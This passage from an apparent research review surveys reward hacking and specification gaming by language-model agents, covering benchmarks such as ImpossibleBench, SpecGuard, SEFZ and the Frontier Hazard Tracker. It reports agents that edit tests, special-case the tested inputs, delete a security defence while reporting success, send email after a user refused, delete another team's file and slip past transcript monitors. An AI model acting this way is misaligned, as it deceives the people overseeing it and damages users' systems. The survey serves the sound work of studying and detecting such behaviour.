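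Each checker was used in only one run, but the comparison isolates the effect of the gap. An auditor who stopped the first run at step 200 would have concluded that the model was not exploiting the checker. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict this kind of delay from a few earlier training runs. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a flaw. That definition suits engineers who want to stop a run in time, but an auditor would want to see the first exploit, even if exploits are still rare.

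### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Engineers don't need to train a model to discover that a checker accepts bad answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing the checker before training, by feeding it wrong answers made to look right. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, software tool commands, and short programs, along with a stricter version of each. An answer that the faulty checker accepts and the strict one rejects points to a flaw.

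The faulty checkers accepted 83 per cent of wrong arithmetic answers, 87 per cent of wrong commands and 56 per cent of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Ray also added the stricter requirements one at a time. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83 to 23 per cent. Checking for contradictory answers then made no difference, and a tighter limit on rounding eliminated the remaining errors. For programs, refusing to accept printed text as a result and adding hidden tests were enough to eliminate the errors.

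Ray then had a search program choose from a fixed pool of answer templates, guided only by the reward. It found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four attempts in all of them. Whether this is strong evidence that optimisation finds gaps depends on what was in the pool. If about three quarters of the templates were exploits, picking at random would do as well. The language models in the other studies had to produce their exploits themselves.

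Ray also planted the bugs and designed the wrong answers, so the high error rates do not show how many flaws real checkers have. When he tried the method on math-verify, a checker in real use, it accepted 10 of the 60 answers he had labelled wrong. All ten contained the correct number but not in the required final-answer format, so whether these are errors depends on how strict the checker is supposed to be.

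Fuzzing takes far less computing than a training run, and it would probably have caught the contract that accepts 0 for every input. But it needs a stricter checker, or a person, to identify the bad answers. To expose the missing fire clause, an engineer would have to compare the door formula with one that already mentions fire.

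## How often language-model agents exploit flawed task specifications

Some researchers test already trained models by giving them tasks with flawed specifications and counting how often they exploit the flaws. Most of these models work as agents, which run commands, edit files and revise their work after seeing the results. The specification is usually an English description with a set of tests or rules, and rarely a formula in temporal logic.

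Suppose an agent has to write the software for the train doors, and its work counts as finished when the tests pass. A single "cheating rate" can mix three flaws:

| Flaw | Example | How an agent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Neither the description nor the tests mention fire | Write a controller that ignores emergencies |
| Contradiction | The description says the doors stay shut on a moving train, but one test expects them to open | Write code that opens them in exactly the case tested |
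| Unprotected checker | The agent can edit the test file | Delete the failing test |

An auditor looking for missing clauses cares most about omissions, but many of the published rates come from contradictions or unprotected checkers.

### Tests that make honest success impossible

A benchmark score doesn't normally show whether an agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by altering the tests so that no honest solution can pass. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version of each task, a language model changed one expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added the altered copy, so a function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

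The instructions told agents to follow the description, to stop and report any faulty test, and not to edit the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On the one-off puzzles it passed only 2.9 per cent. (GPT-5 and the other models in this experiment are now well behind the best available.)

These rates include only successful cheats, so they miss failed attempts to fool a test. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, perhaps partly because their attempts succeeded more often. Agents also cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form, possibly because a shortcut through a large program requires some understanding of it.

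The agents cheated in four ways: they edited the tests, wrote code that detected the tested input, counted calls so as to answer differently the second time, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything. Only the first method depends on the test file being unprotected. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79 per cent of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of their cheats. Making the tests read-only therefore helped much more with some models than with others. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, non-conflicting tasks.

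Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under strict ones. o3's rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The loosest instructions asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests, so some of this cheating was arguably obedience. But both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time without the request to pass all the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent. The tests were just as contradictory as before, so an auditor who saw only the 9 per cent would have badly underestimated the problem.

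Reading the agents' transcripts does not reliably reveal cheating. Language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent had to stop a program from using outdated option names. It instead made the program prefer the outdated name, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its justification of "backward compatibility".

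### Proving a contradiction before the agent starts

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report in *SpecGuard* that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on SWE-bench at a rate of 81 per cent, presumably on tasks altered in this way. They present this as a headline figure and do not describe the experiment behind it. They also give an example of a harmful cheat. In one task, an agent was told to preserve a defence that changes a user's session identifier so that an attacker who knows the old one cannot use it. When an altered test conflicted with the defence, the agent deleted the defence and reported that all the tests passed.

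Their tool, SpecGuard, looks for the contradiction before any coding agent sees the task. It uses a language model in three separate roles, followed by the proof checker Lean:

1. The model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for each input.
2. In a fresh role, it translates the tests into Lean without judging them.
3. It then writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the function and compares the output with the answer the test expects.
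4. Lean runs the comparison and, if a test fails, certifies that the function and the tests disagree.

For example, the web framework Django should print years with four digits. The Lean function turns year 1 into "0001", but an altered test expects "001". Any program that agrees with the function must fail that test. In symbols, SpecGuard tries to prove

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

meaning that no implementation f satisfies both the description and the tests, as formalised. This is close to the realizability check described earlier, with two documents in place of one.

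Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 altered SWE-bench tasks and measured false alarms on the unaltered originals. "Detected" includes both conflicts with a Lean certificate and those found only by running the Lean function. The judge in the last row is GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same material, with five votes. All figures are percentages.

| System | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
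|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard with Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| Model judge | 60.2 | – | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The best detection rate, 72.8 per cent, and the best certification rate, 51.1 per cent, come from different models. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both systems, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard. But SpecGuard missed only 8.1 per cent of the conflicts, against 39.8 per cent for the judge, because it returned "inconclusive" for about a third of the tasks while the judge always gave a definite verdict. This is an advantage because nobody mistakes a doubtful task for a sound one, but somebody has to deal with the doubtful ones. Treating "inconclusive" as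 a warning would catch about 92 per cent of the conflicts and hold back roughly 24 per cent of the sound tasks.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in this experiment. If 50 of 1,000 tasks contained a contradiction, SpecGuard would raise about 29 correct alarms and 57 false ones at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates.

A certificate proves something about the Lean versions of the description and the tests, which may not match the originals. An annotator with experience in Lean inspected 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful. One certificate was vacuous because its connector reported a failure regardless of the test's expected result. Its verdict was still correct because every task in the sample had a known contradiction, but the same proof would have been a false alarm on a sound task.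 Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69 per cent to the connector and none to Lean's proof checking.

SpecGuard was also tested on 22 faulty tests that developers had reported on GitHub in 2026. It found 9 of the conflicts, 8 of which it certified. It missed one and was undecided on the other 12. Natural mistakes therefore seem harder for it than planted ones, though the sample is small.

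SpecGuard detects contradictions. Like a realizability check, it cannot detect a clause that is missing from both the description and the tests, but it can give a hint when only the description omits the clause. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentions. One description, for instance, was about stacking matrices, and the test was about multiplying them. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the correct answer in such cases, and an auditor could take that answer as a sign that the test's author cared about something the description leaves out. But GPT-5.6 Sol produced a certificate in 32 per cent of its runs on these tasks. The requirement in those proofs must have come from the existing code or the model's general knowledge.

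### Gaming in sales, email and data entry

Coding agents can run their tests again and again, which is an unusually good opportunity to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, most of them unrelated to coding. Several turn on something that the scoring leaves out:

- In a sales setting, the agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that a colleague made.
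- In a data-entry setting, the file describing one task is empty. The agent games the specification if it invents an answer and does not mention the missing description.
- In a customer-service setting, the agent should send every customer a link for rating it. It can raise its rating by leaving out the link when the customer is angry.

Other settings contain contradictions. Two include a programming problem with a wrong test. In another, the prompt shows that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will probably score highest.

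Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In the data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and summarised an article that did not exist.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming was higher after training in every pair, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to complete complicated tasks and so had little chance to cheat. Longer reasoning raised the rate for all six models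 tested, but the error bars overlapped for three.

In the customer-service and email settings, the score is the difference between two conditions, with negative differences counted as zero, so random variation can raise a model's average but never lower it below zero. The prompts also reveal some of the flaws. The data-entry prompt mentions that the scoring code applies only a loose check, and the multiple-choice prompt identifies the wrong answer that will score well. These settings mainly measure whether a model will use a flaw it knows about, and provide little evidence about whether it could discover one.

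### Safety rules that look sound on paper

An agent can also defeat a specification even when doing so earns it no score. Developers extend agents with "skills", folders of English instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a request calls for them. Many contain safety rules, such as asking the user before deleting a document. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEFZ, a tool that searches for ordinary requests that lead an agent to break a skill's own rules.

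The tool first turns each rule into a forbidden pattern with a source, a sink and a gate. For the rule about deletion, the source is the user's request, the sink is a delete command and the gate is a confirmation. A language model writes requests and rewords them, an agent carries them out in a sandbox, and software labels each step of the trace. A violation is a path from source to sink that does not pass through the gate. A simple LTL version of the rule would be

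(¬delete U confirmed) ∨ G ¬delete,

although this formula would let one confirmation cover every later deletion. Each trace also gets a score for how close it came to the forbidden pattern, which guides the next request much as robustness guides a falsifier.

SEFZ found violations in 120 of 402 skills, or 29.9 per cent, after an average search of 11 minutes per skill. Li, Wen and colleagues chose the 402 from a marketplace of 13,433 because they contained explicit safety rules and handled something sensitive, so the figure does not describe skills in general. The tool ran each request three times and merged the traces, so a merged trace could contain a path that no single run took.

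One skill required confirmation before unlocking a door. Its script requested this through a keyboard prompt, which an agent doesn't have, and counted no reply as approval. A second command in the same skill could operate the lock without any check. Another skill required a "yes" before sending email. When the user refused, the agent sent the message anyway, reasoning that the user had already confirmed it by supplying the subject and text.

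Reading the rules often failed to reveal such defects. The rule about the keyboard prompt, for instance, is clear to someone who imagines a person at the keyboard. Li, Wen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate every rule for clarity and precision, and in 46 of the 120 skills with violations it rated all the rules as well written. A reviewer who relied on this model would therefore have passed more than a third of the skills that failed in use. A human expert might have done better. The result also doesn't show whether poor ratings predict violations, which would require a comparison with the ratings of the other 282 skills.

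Two of the six recurring defects resemble the flaws in the door example. Some rules cover too little; one skill for managing remote computers, for example, requires confirmation before adding a machine but not before removing one. Others contradict each other, as in a payment skill that forbids collecting sensitive personal data but requires a name, email address and phone number to sign up.

SEFZ can find this sort of omission only if it already has a pattern for one. It adds a few general patterns to every search, covering unconfirmed deletion, remote commands and access to credentials. Li, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond these patterns, SEFZ cannot detect a rule that is entirely absent from the specification.

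### Tampering and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Some benchmarks separate tampering from other shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) lets agents see and edit the test files but holds back up to 30 per cent of the tests. Code that only recognises the visible inputs will usually fail the hidden tests, and a changed test file reveals tampering. For agents that build machine-learning models, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish changing how the score is computed from training on the test data, and record file changes and file access to tell them apart. An engineer can prevent much of this by moving the checker out of the agent's reach, but that does not correct an omission in the specification.

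The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Its single score combines several types of cheating, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

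An average over scenarios can hide a single scenario that deserves an auditor's immediate attention. A rate of 0.8 per cent, for example, could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

The rates also differ too much between studies to describe a fixed trait of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 81 per cent, while the newer GPT-6.2 Sol's was 1.1 per cent on different tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use, and severe evasion of monitoring in about the same share. None of these figures estimates how many real specifications are flawed, because researchers planted most of the flaws or chose tasks that contained an opportunity to cheat.

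### Missing a gap and declining to exploit it

A successful exploit is good evidence about a specification. If an agent passes every test with a controller that shuts passengers in during a fire, the auditor has a concrete gap and can repair it. The absence of exploits is much harder to interpret. An agent exploits a gap successfully only if it notices the gap, uses it, and carries the trick off, so

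exploit rate = P(notices) × P(uses it, having noticed) × P(succeeds, having used it).

A low exploit rate is not evidence that a specification is complete. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that contained shortcuts by design, and at least one model had an exploit rate of 0 per cent. A low rate also does not show how often an agent notices a gap. If every attempted exploit succeeds, an agent with a 1 per cent exploit rate may notice the gap in every run and decline to use it in 99 of 100, or it may notice the gap in only one run and use it then. The first agent could tell the auditor about the gap if asked, but the second would probably have nothing to report.

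Developers want models that decline to exploit gaps in a task specification, and the better they succeed, the less an agent's ordinary behaviour will reveal about those gaps. An agent that exploits gaps freely is more useful for finding them, but it can still miss some.

An agent may also break a rule it has noticed. In cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts an action as cheating if the rules prohibit it or it goes outside the permitted scope. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. An agent that exploits an omission in the rules may not be cheating under this definition, because no written rule prohibits the action.

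Agents may also start exploiting a flaw when their circumstances change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone, even though the flaw was already present, usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. An accepted cheat both reveals the shortcut and suggests that using it is allowed, so the 94 per cent figure does not show which mattered more. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which suggests that permission was not the whole explanation.

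An auditor can avoid much of this ambiguity by instructing an agent to look for gaps and report them, as LLM-Falsifier instructs a model to look for violations of a formula. The agent then has little reason to decline, although it may still miss some gaps. To estimate how many it misses, the auditor could plant gaps and count how many the agent reports, but the count would be a fair guide only if the planted gaps were as hard to find as the real ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) also plants detectable exploits, in command-line tasks, but uses them to measure how often agents exploit them.

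Some of these results apply to temporal logic more directly than others. A program can pass a set of tests by recognising their inputs, but it cannot satisfy G(moving → closed) that way, because a proof of the formula covers every moment of every run. A proof checker still needs protection from tampering, as in the Dafny training study. The results about omissions apply most directly, but omissions are the flaw that these experiments isolate least well.
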